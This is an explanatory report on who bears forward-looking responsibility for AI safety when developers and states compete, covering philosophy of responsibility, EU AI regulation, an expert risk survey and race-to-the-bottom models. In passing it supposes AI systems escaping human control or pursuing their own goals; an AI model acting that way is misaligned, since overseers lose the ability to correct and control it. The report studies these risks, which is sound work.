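# The AI race and who takes responsibility for AI safety: states, firms and the norm of competition

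## What does it mean to be responsible for AI safety in advance, and what is a competition norm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of this work has to happen before anything goes wrong. It includes testing a model before release, withholding it if the tests go badly, and making and enforcing rules that require others to do so. The companies and governments that could do this work are also competitors. A company that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that requires such delays may fear losing its standing against other countries. How much the expectation of competition affects the duty to prevent harm is partly a factual question and partly an ethical one, and both parts require defining some terms.

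This section uses one invented example throughout. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has finished training a new model. Its safety team wants six months of testing before release, but its managers expect a rival to release a comparable model in three months. The government of the country where both companies operate is considering a rule that would require six months of testing for every model of this kind. The new model has not hurt anyone so far. The developer must decide whether to delay the release, and the government must decide whether to require the delay.

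### Responsibility before and after the fact

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking what someone is responsible for can mean asking about fault or about duties, such as a parent's responsibility to care for a child. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to praise, blame or liability for something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that some future state of affairs comes about.

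The key phrase in this definition is "see to it that". Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, write it as a formula: an agent *i* has an obligation to see to it that φ, where φ is a state of affairs. In the case above, *i* is the developer and φ is "the model is safe when it goes out". The two kinds of responsibility differ in the standpoint of the person judging, and the date of the judgment matters little. Someone may ask today whether the developer would be to blame if the model caused a disaster next year. That question is still backward-looking, because the person asking it imagines a later time when the disaster has happened and nobody can undo it.

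Van de Poel and Sand take their account of "seeing to it" from the political theorist Robert Goodin. The agent satisfies itself that some process is at work that will bring the outcome about, checks periodically that the process is working as it should, and changes or replaces it if it is not. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passenger safety. She must see that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them. She need not be able to prevent every accident, and if a storm or a terrorist attack injures passengers, she may still have fulfilled her responsibility. Conversely, a developer that releases a model without testing it has not seen to its safety, even if the model happens to be harmless.

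Responsibility in this sense leaves the agent some room to choose the means, whereas a duty, as van de Poel and Sand use the word, usually requires a particular act. A safety duty is a specific obligation of this kind, such as testing a model, delaying it or enforcing a rule. The developer is responsible for the model being safe. The six-month delay is one safety duty that might follow from that responsibility, but a manager could argue in good faith that four months with better tests would do as well.

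An agent can be responsible for safety in advance without having caused a problem. Blame needs a link between the agent and a past event, and before the release there is no such event. A city council is responsible for safe roads although it built none of the cars. Hedlund (2022) argues in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* that forward-looking responsibility depends on the ability to affect what happens next rather than on past causation. Goodin held that such responsibility means little unless someone can call the agent to account for neglecting it, while Hedlund replies that neither blame nor forward-looking responsibility strictly requires the other. In practice, one easily leads to the other. Persson and Hedlund (2021) note in *The future of AI in our hands* that an agent that neglects its duty may incur blame, and the blame may bring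 a new duty to clean up.

When a company says it "takes responsibility for safety", it may mean that it will test its models, that it will pay for damage, or merely that it built them. To avoid such ambiguity, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. They warn that speakers can exploit the confusion to avoid liability or moral accountability.

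### What an agent must be able to do

Hedlund argues that only a moral agent, one able to recognise a moral question and judge it, can bear forward-looking responsibility. The agent must also be free to act, though she adds that social practices always limit this freedom to some extent. A rival's release date is one such limit, and people disagree about how much it excuses. Finally, the agent must be able to make a difference to the outcome. Most arguments about AI races eventually depend on this efficacy condition.

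For Van de Poel and Sand, efficacy requires that the agent know at least one feasible process that leads to φ, and be able to monitor that process and intervene in it so that φ results under normal circumstances. If efficacy required the power to guarantee φ whatever happened, nobody would be responsible for much. Suppose nobody yet knows a test that would reveal the new model's dangers. On this account, it would be improper to assign the developer responsibility for a safe release, because it knows no process that leads to one. But the developer does know a process that leads to no unsafe release, which is to leave the model unreleased.

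Whether an actor can bring about φ therefore depends on how we describe φ. A developer can ensure that its own model is safe when released, but it can't ensure that no untested model of this strength reaches the public in the next six months, because a rival may release one. The government can bring about this wider outcome among companies under its laws, but not among companies abroad. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether delaying alone is pointless, because they have different outcomes in mind.

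An agent can also gain efficacy after taking responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman worried about traffic in her neighbourhood who has no power over speed limits, so it would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for them. She may still take on the responsibility herself if she reasonably believes that she can acquire the power, for example by organising her neighbours or winning a seat on the council. Likewise, the developer cannot today stop its rival from releasing early, but it could take on the aim of industry-wide testing and press for the rule that would bring it about. Van de Poel and Sand think such a commitment is usually praiseworthy rather than required. It comes closer to being required when the danger is grave and urgent, when the agent has capabilities that others lack, or when it already has some connection with the problem. A frontier developer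 seems to meet the last two conditions, and the first if its own safety team is right.

Persson and Hedlund also argue that "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, limits both what one may ask of an agent and how the person or body asking may behave. They imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances but denies it any say over them. A government would be doing the same if it made an agency responsible for the safety of new models without giving it the right to examine a model or hold it back.

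### Who should bear the duty

Several agents will usually meet these conditions, so choosing among them requires further grounds. Hedlund proposes contribution, benefit and position, and adds cost.

The contribution principle, known in climate politics as "polluter pays", gives the duty to whoever caused the problem. It seems to fit this case badly, because the model has not caused any harm. Persson and Hedlund meet the same difficulty when they apply ideas of desert to AI, and they solve it by holding that an agent can acquire a duty by creating a risk as well as by causing harm. On that reading, the duty falls first on the developer, since it made the model. Others, such as the suppliers of its chips and the researchers whose published methods it used, have smaller shares. Dividing up causal shares is hard even after an accident, and here one would have to do it for an accident that may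 never happen.

The benefit principle holds that those who gain from an activity should answer for its ill effects. If the model succeeds, the gains go to the developer's shareholders, to its customers and, through taxes and perhaps military advantage, to the state, so responsibility extends well beyond the company. The principle is difficult to apply in advance because, as Hedlund says, future benefits are even harder to estimate than past ones. Benefit also seems a better reason for making someone pay than for making them act. A customer can help pay for testing through a higher subscription fee but cannot carry out a test.

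The position principle assigns the duty to whoever is well placed to act, regardless of history. The developer is in the best position to test because it knows the model and has the staff and computers, but only the government can make the rival wait as well. The principle is attractive when matters are urgent, but Hedlund thinks that ignoring who caused what creates a problem of legitimacy, and that the principle risks giving more power to those who already have plenty. For example, a developer that designs its own tests gains a large say in what "safe" means.

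The most capable agent may still have a claim to be spared if acting would burden it far more than it would burden someone else who is capable enough. If the developer waited six months alone, it would end up three months behind its rival. Imposing the same wait on both would leave them level, with only the customers kept waiting. That is a reason for the government to have the duty of bringing about the delay. *Distribution of responsibility, ability and competition* (Graafland, 2003) extends this reasoning to ordinary consumer markets. It argues that competition there lowers companies' profits and raises consumers' welfare, and that since responsibility depends on ability, some of it moves from the companies to the consumers. It is doubtful that this applies to frontier AI, because few users could tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, whereas a shopper who has saved money on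 coffee can spend it on coffee grown under better conditions.

One could accept all four grounds for responsibility without assigning all of it to one party. The developer should probably test, its investors and customers should help pay, and the government should make sure that all developers wait.

Persson and Hedlund reach a similar mixture by applying to AI five principles from the debate over who should do what about climate change (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability). Effectiveness and ability favour giving responsibility to large companies and powerful governments. But they argue that effectiveness cannot be the only test, because an arrangement that those affected see as grossly unfair will not work. AI also differs from climate change in that guiding it brings influence, while cutting emissions is mostly a burden, from which it makes sense to excuse the poor and the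 vulnerable. Excusing the people most vulnerable to a technology from all responsibility for it also leaves them out of the decision, and Persson and Hedlund fear that the powerful could use the excuse deliberately.

### Companies, states and many hands

This report has so far treated "the developer" and "the government" as if each were a person. Hedlund allows this for organised bodies with a collective aim, institutional rules and real decision-making procedures, because such bodies can decide and act in ways that do not reduce to the sum of what their members do. Porter and colleagues are more cautious, holding that an institution's moral agency is ultimately the combined agency of the people in it. Persson and Hedlund doubt that organisations are responsible in any deep sense but find it practical to treat them as if they were, as the law does. On all these views, the company can bear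 the duty in the case of the six-month delay. They differ on how much remains to be said about individuals once the company has accepted that duty, and for Porter and colleagues a great deal does. Porter and colleagues also hold that AI systems are not moral agents at all. If the developer has another AI model run its tests, the duty to test stays with the developer.

Responsibility is harder to assign when people contribute to a result that none of them controls. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces this "problem of many hands" to Dennis Thompson's work on government, where so many officials have a part in a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for its results. The problem is backward-looking when something has gone wrong and nobody can find the culprit, and forward-looking when a task needs many people and belongs to no one in particular. When the developer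 releases the model after three weeks of tests, the safety team may have reported its worries, the product team may have met its deadline and the board may have relied on both, so each can say it did its job.

A company at least has a board that can be assigned full responsibility, but rival companies and rival states have no equivalent, and "the industry" has no procedure for making decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* distinguishes two senses of "collective responsibility", one spread across a set of individual actors and the other held by a collective agent itself. A group of competing developers can have only the first until it organises itself.

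A loose group may have a duty to organise. *Collective responsibility for climate change* (Hormio, 2023) reports an influential argument by the philosopher Virginia Held that such a group can be responsible for failing to cooperate against a harm, provided that a reasonable person could see what the group had to do and that the result would plainly be good. Many writers accept something like this for climate change. The first condition is harder to meet for AI, because reasonable people still disagree about which tests, and how many months of testing, would be enough.

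Hormio also describes the thought that makes such groups so hard to change: if my act makes no difference by itself, why should I refrain? Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three strangers, each unaware of the others, pour a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it, so the lake would still have died if any one of the three had held back. Under a strict test of control, none of the three is responsible, which seems absurd. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a looser test, which an agent meets if their act would have decided the outcome in some possible scenario, but they admit that this may be too loose.

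The excuse looks even weaker for three developers than for the three strangers, because developers watch each other closely and could talk. But another difference from climate change strengthens the excuse. Any state that reduces its emissions reduces the total harm or risk, whatever the others do. Whether one developer's delay helps in the same way depends on the kind of danger. If every badly tested model adds to the accidents and misuse, having one fewer reduces the harm. If the danger is a single catastrophe that any one such model could set off, one developer's delay removes one possible source but leaves its rivals' models in place.

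### Norm, incentive and narrative

Suppose the developer releases the model early and says that competition left it no choice. This explanation could mean any of three things.

A competitive incentive is a gain from moving faster than a rival, and it exists whether or not anyone thinks racing is proper. A competition norm is a shared expectation that keeping up with rivals or beating them is proper and comes first, so that safety has to be justified by how it serves that goal. A race narrative is a public claim that states or firms are in a contest with a finish line and a winner. Hedlund treats competition as a norm when she says that participants in the European Union's policy process seem to take innovation and competition as given values. People often use the word "race" for all three, and they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

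The developer can have an incentive to release early even without a competition norm. If its accountants calculate that waiting will lose it a fifth of its expected customers, it will be tempted not to wait, even if everyone involved, from the engineers to the minister, believes that testing comes first and nobody talks of a race.

A competition norm can exist without competitive pressure. Suppose that the rival has gone bankrupt, no other company is within two years of the developer, and no politician is making speeches about winning. The developer could now wait and lose almost no ground to competitors. Yet the officials who draft the testing rule still have to attach a study of its effects on competitiveness, while nobody has to attach a study of safety to a proposal for faster release, and the officials do not find this difference odd.

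The narrative of a race can also exist in speeches alone. A president may declare every week that the country is in an AI race that only one nation can win, while the regulator applies its testing rule without considering rivals and the developer has nothing to gain by hurrying because its customers have signed long contracts.

These three call for different evidence. To identify an incentive, researchers look at payoffs. They can compare market shares after early and late releases, look at contracts lost during a delay, or run experiments that vary the reward for speed and observe what the players do. To identify a narrative, they look at public language, and can count and date claims that there is a race and that someone will win it. Such a count does not establish that the speakers believe these claims or act on them.

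A norm is the hardest to show because the evidence for it is a pattern in how people justify themselves to one another. One sign is that a proposal to wait needs a defence while a proposal to hurry does not. Another is that colleagues disapprove of someone who suggests holding back, even when doing so would have little downside. The expectation has to be shared, so one minister's enthusiasm is not enough. A sentence in a policy paper promising that safety rules will not harm competitiveness is weak evidence by itself, since its drafter may hold the norm or may only be trying to placate an industry that has an incentive to complain. Changing the incentive would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the government bound the rival to the same six-month delay, so that the developer lost no ground by waiting. If the objections stopped, the incentive was probably behind them. If officials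 still treated the delay as slightly improper and apologised for it, a norm would be the better explanation. Real policy seldom allows such a clear comparison, so claims about norms are less certain than claims about speeches.

The distinction matters in practice because a rule that binds every competitor can remove much of the gain from hurrying, but would not by itself change anyone's idea of what is proper. Where that idea is strong enough, the legislature may never pass the rule.

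### Assigning, accepting and carrying out

A duty can fail when it is assigned, accepted or carried out. To assign a duty is to say who bears it, as the government does when it passes its rule. The bearer accepts the duty by acknowledging it, as the developer would by publishing a promise of six months' testing. The developer would then carry it out by giving the safety team the model, the time and the authority to stop the release.

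Van de Poel and Sand give the general form of an assignment as "agent *j* attributes to agent *i* the responsibility for φ". When *i* and *j* are the same, the agent is taking responsibility, which combines the first two steps. When they are different, one step can happen without the other, and the parties have reasons to keep the steps separate. *Responsibility for AI* (2026), a roundtable report from the National University of Singapore (NUS), describes developers who may try to limit their liability, companies deploying AI that want as little responsibility as possible for what they do not control, and governments anxious to protect citizens without stifling innovation. Each has a motive to assign a duty to someone else. Learning what people would accept requires asking them, and Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, have studied how experts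 with influence over AI think about the distribution.

Van de Poel and Sand think that an agent is responsible for matters beyond its present control only if it accepts that responsibility. A diplomat whose superiors tell her to solve the conflict in the Middle East has a task, but it becomes her moral responsibility only once she takes it on. They think acceptance isn't needed for matters within the agent's control, where it should assume whatever responsibilities others could reasonably attribute to it, even if nobody has done so. The developer cannot escape the duty to test its own model by not mentioning it, but it could decline responsibility for its rival's conduct.

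A developer that accepts responsibility may still not act on it. It may promise six months of testing, hear in the third month that its rival has released, and cut the tests short. It may also test thoroughly while its lawyers insist that it had no obligation to. A competition norm could affect whether responsibility is assigned, accepted or acted on. It might keep the government from proposing the rule, lead the developer to promise the delay only if others do the same, or make the safety team's request for a fourth month seem disloyal. Evidence of these effects would be in legislative drafts, in the wording of company policies, and in test records and release dates that outsiders rarely see. Policy documents are the easiest of these to obtain, and they mostly record how responsibility is assigned.

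## What evidence is there that competition works as a norm in AI policy?

The European Union (EU) prepared its AI law in public over several years, and the drafts, replies and expert opinions are a good record of how policymakers justify safety duties to one another. Maria Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund University, studied that record in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*. She concluded that competition was the primary value in the process and worked as a norm that framed the approach to responsibility. Her study ends in April 2021, three years before the EU adopted binding rules, so her conclusion can be checked against what the EU did afterwards.

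### Five years of documents

The process began in 2016, when the European Parliament called for action on autonomous machines and urged the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to propose rules. Hedlund follows it from there to the Commission's formal proposal for a regulation in April 2021. Her material includes:

- the Commission's 2017 reply to the Parliament, which it published as a blog post
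- a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a permanent advisory body
- the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018, in their draft version (2018) and their final one (2019)
- the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

She chose these early papers because the first framing of an issue often steers the rest of a policy process.

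She first skimmed them for relevant passages, then read those passages closely to find who was given which obligation. She used the definition of forward-looking responsibility and the principles of contribution, benefit and position as a guide. The passages covered many subjects, including driverless vehicles, biased algorithms and transparency, and she selected three for analysis. She used "ethics by design", the idea of building ethical norms into AI systems, as an example of remedying harm. Her example of preventing harm was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability or more across most tasks. The third subject was competition, which she treated as part of the setting in which the EU distributed responsibility.

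Hedlund's study is careful interpretive work by one reader. She does not report how often any phrase occurs, and no second person coded the passages. She also treated competition as a norm from the start, so her study can illustrate how such a norm would appear in texts, but it does not test that reading against a rival one.

### Safety, provided that innovation does not suffer

In its 2017 reply, the Commission wrote that any measure under consideration "should not stifle innovation". Its 2021 proposal stressed the need for "a legal framework that is innovation-friendly". Hedlund frequently finds similar wording in both early and late documents. In all of them, safety and ethics have the highest priority until they would hamper development and competition.

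Talk of leadership grew over the same period. A 2016 study for the Parliament suggested that Europe "could" become the global leader in AI. A year later the Commission was calling for investment so that the EU could "stay in the lead". By 2020 the Parliament had a special committee on AI, whose chair said that Europe could still close the gap if it acted soon enough. In these statements, Europe went from defending a lead to catching up with the United States and China, but the call to compete harder stayed the same. An expectation that persists whether Europe is thought to be ahead or behind looks more like a norm than a calculation. This evidence is weak, though, because the statements came from different people, and both a leader and a laggard can have good reasons to invest.

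If competition works as a norm, caution should need a defence and speed should not. The Commission's promises that safety measures would not harm innovation fit the first half of that pattern. The second half is less clear, because if speed needed no defence, plans to promote AI would appear without assurances about ethics, and these documents contain many. Hedlund answers that the order of the argument shows that promoting AI takes priority. The documents start from how AI can be advantageous and then ask how ethics can help. None of them begins by asking what kind of society people want and whether AI would contribute to it.

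The EU's limited legal powers offer another explanation for some of this language. The treaties give the EU no general power to make products safe, so it regulates them mostly through its power to harmonise the internal market. Even an official who cared only about safety would have to explain how a safety rule helps the market to function. Hedlund notes that the 2021 proposal links trustworthy AI to a functioning single market, but that link may be partly a legal formality. This does not explain the talk of global leadership, which no treaty requires.

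### A limit and a spur

The High-Level Expert Group's final guidelines recommended "responsible competitiveness", in which Europe would become a leader in cutting-edge AI by making its AI ethical. The Commission adopted the idea and described the EU as well placed to lead the world in promoting ethical uses of the technology. Hedlund compares this with the EU's long dispute over biological patents in the 1980s and 1990s. In the AI process, ethics became a way to compete, whereas policymakers in the patent dispute had focused on competition and growth and brought in ethics only after strong opposition, to reassure the public.

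A company that has to identify and manage the risks of its AI systems must spend money and staff time on this, which may weaken it against rivals, and the burden could be heaviest for very small firms. Companies also have less freedom to spend on ethics when everyone expects them to strengthen Europe's economy. The Commission reported that stakeholders had warned it against "conflicting obligations". According to Hedlund, the Commission never said explicitly how to resolve the conflict between competitiveness and safety, although its references to "responsible innovation" suggest that it hoped to avoid choosing between them.

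Competition can also give companies reasons to accept a duty. Monitoring a product after its sale is expensive in the short run, but it can help with marketing and public relations. Designers who have the task of building values into AI also gain a say in choosing those values. In earlier work, van de Poel and Sand feared that the risk of being blamed for a failed product would discourage innovators from learning about its dangers, so they proposed insuring innovators against such failures. Hedlund thinks this insurance could make innovators more willing to accept responsibility for preventing risks, and so also help with the competitive race.

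The evidence for these two effects is uneven. There is little doubt that precaution costs money. The encouraging effect depends on customers preferring ethical AI enough to pay for it, and Hedlund does not identify a company that accepted a duty for that reason. She says that this side of the norm seems to need some promotion. A company that accepts a duty because it helps sales also has a reason to drop it when it no longer does.

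Her sources are official papers, so they also don't show whether developers would have accepted the duties that public bodies and their advisers proposed.

### How general intelligence left the drafts

The most striking change Hedlund reports is in the treatment of AGI. In 2017 the Commission set aside "speculative" issues in favour of concrete problems. The experts' 2018 draft guidelines nevertheless raised the possibility that self-improving AGI might one day conflict with keeping humans responsible. The final version, a year later, presented this as a hypothetical that some people considered a long-term concern and many others thought unrealistic. Both versions still advised keeping such concerns in view. The White Paper then introduced the category of "high-risk" AI, with examples such as recruitment software and remote biometric identification. The 2021 proposal kept the category and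 dealt with concerns that one could reasonably anticipate in the near future. It did not discuss AGI, although it promised a "future-proof" definition of AI.

Hedlund thinks this neglects a duty to prevent harm, because the stakes would be high even if AGI were very unlikely. She attributes the change mainly to political actors. At a Commission workshop in 2018, several member states asked for realistic scenarios and complained that debates about dystopian ones, such as killer robots, were hindering beneficial AI. Politicians tend to prefer problems that fall within their terms of office. Companies were also well represented, and they probably preferred to talk about the products they were already working on. She suggests only in a footnote, and tentatively, that the member states' attitude may have reflected the focus on growth and competition.

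The disappearance of AGI is weak evidence of a competition norm, because AGI would have disappeared in much the same way if officials had believed the many experts who called it unrealistic. Its disappearance does support Hedlund's broader finding that the process favoured short-term problems with technical solutions.

### What the EU did next

A document study can show that policymakers described safety in terms of competition, but not that they would have imposed stronger duties otherwise, because there is no comparable case of an EU that didn't use this language. The language could have weakened the duties. It could equally have made them acceptable to governments and companies that would have blocked a law presented as slowing industry down. It may also have had no effect on the duties.

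In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding regulation that was stricter on one important point than the 2021 proposal with which Hedlund's study ends. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. The final Act added a separate set of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and include those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since August 2025, these providers have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act's preamble lists problems of human control among the dangers to consider, so part of the concern that had faded from the guidelines returned in the law.

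In November 2023, during the final negotiations, the governments of France, Germany and Italy were still using the argument from competition. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, and warned about the effect on innovation. They lost on the main point, so the norm, if it was one, did not keep these duties out of the law, though nobody can say whether the duties would have been heavier without it. Public alarm after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have changed the politics more than any shift in values.

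In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The Act had already bound these companies for a year, but until then the Commission could not penalise them for failing to carry out their duties.

The EU postponed other duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Most of the high-risk duties, which cover uses such as recruitment, were due to apply six days later, on 2 August 2026, but the new law postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the high-risk duties for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

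The official reason for the delay was that the system was not ready. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were to use to comply, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise those companies. This reason resembles the efficacy condition and does not depend on competition.

Competitiveness was a declared aim of the whole Omnibus package. The Commission presented it as a way to reduce companies' costs and encourage innovation, as part of a simplification programme that drew on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The missing standards explain why these particular duties were delayed, while competitiveness helps to explain why the Commission was willing to reopen a law that was barely a year old. The Commission could have adopted its own specifications instead of waiting, since the Act allows this when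 standards are late. But writing them would also have taken time, so its choice does not prove that it put competition first.

The Omnibus also added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, and it left the duties on general-purpose models in force. Together, these decisions suggest that competitiveness influenced the timing of some safety duties more than their existence. A further postponement after the standards are ready would be better evidence that competition takes priority.

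The Act's reach also helps to separate the norm from the incentive. It applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, so within Europe an American developer faces the same duties as a French one. Complaints about competitiveness continued despite this common rule, which is roughly what one would expect if competition works as a norm. But European firms also sell abroad, where their rivals may face lighter rules, and fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Either of these could still give firms a competitive incentive to complain.

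### Who experts think should act

Official papers give the positions of institutions, but individuals with influence over AI may think differently. Hedlund and Persson therefore interviewed such people at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations about responsibility for developing AI in a safe and democratic direction. The answers differed, but the respondents treated influence as an important basis for distributing responsibility, which is close to the position principle. By that standard, the respondents bear some of the responsibility themselves, since they were chosen for their influence. Several also thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would entail. Neither observation is about competition, but both suggest that people in the field can discuss who ought to act without first asking how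 this would affect a country's or a company's standing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a much larger group. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see each other's answers and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The list of 24 risks included "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, with a growing risk that they release unsafe systems. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one.

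For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario without new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Competitive dynamics tied with two other risks for the highest average severity. The table shows Saeri and colleagues' figures for four of the five most severe risks.

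| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The absolute numbers may not be reliable, because the experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record in forecasting. Specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. The 95 per cent confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual, 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, reflects only the spread among the people who answered.

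The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by more than half between the columns, while the other three estimates fall by less than half. Saeri and colleagues warn that a large drop may just mean that the risk started higher. That can't explain the difference here, because competitive dynamics started lowest of the four. The experts apparently considered racing relatively easy to restrain. But the survey described the pragmatic efforts in a single sentence, so each expert may have pictured a different set of policies.

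In written comments, one expert expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm probable, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Another thought developers could ease the race with a little coordination. They might form a mutual insurance company, owned by the developers it insured, to police one another and agree on minimum standards. This expert was less confident about rivalry between countries. A third, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, argued that only governance bodies could defuse a race efficiently.

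Most of this evidence concerns competitive incentives. The definition of the risk covers what rivals do and why it is dangerous, but not whether anyone thinks racing is proper. One commenter came closer to describing a norm, though a single comment is limited evidence. The commenter wrote that competitive dynamics directly shape the options that policymakers pursue, and gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, as an example of an institution whose direction can change with the political climate.

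The study is more useful on who should be responsible for AI risks. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One panellist said that people who lack the power to reduce a risk should not be responsible for it.

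MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, divides responsibility into three components: how far an actor should lead the effort, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. The last two correspond roughly to the position and contribution principles. Because experts gave one rating for all three, a 5 for developers could mean that they ought to act, are able to act, or are causing the problem. Even so, the panel took competition seriously and still gave a high responsibility rating to the actors under the most competitive pressure. The experts were not asked whether that pressure excuses anyone, but they did not respond to it by shifting responsibility onto users or the public.

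Saeri and colleagues infer from the same pattern that voluntary action is not enough. A developer that slows down for safety bears the loss itself while everyone shares the benefit, and it has a motive to lobby for weaker rules. The two groups that the experts hold most responsible could then both fail, with developers cutting back on precautions and governments declining to require them. Enforceable rules, they argue, would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Their argument rests more on economics than on the survey, which did not cover the experts' views on which remedies would work.

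The panel included few of the people who would have to accept these duties. Nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company and twelve worked in government, while more than a hundred came from universities. The ratings are a careful record of how outside experts assign responsibility, but they give little indication of whether the developers and governments at the top of the list would acknowledge it.

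## When does rivalry lead competitors to cut safety?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why competition might lead developers to skimp on precautions. Testing a model takes staff, computing power and time, and a developer that spends six months on it may come to market after a rival that spends three. Being first can bring customers who later find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. If the rival then cuts its testing to one month, the careful developer falls further behind and has more reason to cut its own. A race to the bottom can start this way even when every company would prefer that they all be careful.

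In most industries, three checks stop competitors from cutting safety. Customers pay less for products they believe to be dangerous, courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, and regulators keep some products off the market. A company that expects these penalties has a selfish reason to test its products. Askell and colleagues think all three checks exist for AI but are weaker than in other industries. Few buyers can judge how safe a complex model is, so a careless developer can charge much the same price as a careful one. Harm to people who never bought the product costs the developer little unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

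The mechanism also depends on being early bringing an advantage, which is not guaranteed. A company that enters a market second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some business research finds that late entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies seek only profit. They don't believe this, because managers and employees have other motives, which mostly favour caution, but the assumption shows how bad the incentives could be.

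### How dangerous must carelessness be?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model to find out when safe developers do better than unsafe ones. Two developers race through a fixed number of rounds, *W*, and the first to reach a dominant AI system wins a prize, *B*. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Both developers also earn some income from the market during the race.

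Suppose that the prize is so large that the market income and the cost of safety hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round. Two safe developers tie and share the prize, which gives each of them *B*/2*W* a round. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish sooner, so each earns *sB*/2*W* a round if it escapes disaster, or (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* on average. The safe pair does better when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, that is, when

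*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

This condition gives the outcome that would be best for the two developers, but they may not behave that way. To predict behaviour, Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer earns *B*/2*W* against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, who takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe opponent and half as much against an unsafe one. Adding the two cases for each developer, safety spreads when 1/2 is greater than (3/2)(1 − *p*)*s*, that is, when

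*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent, as Han and colleagues also report. The table shows average earnings per round, calculated by applying the formulas to one of their examples, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. It leaves out the small sums from the market and the cost of safety. In every row, a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one.

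| Chance of disaster | Each developer, both safe | Each developer, both unsafe | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

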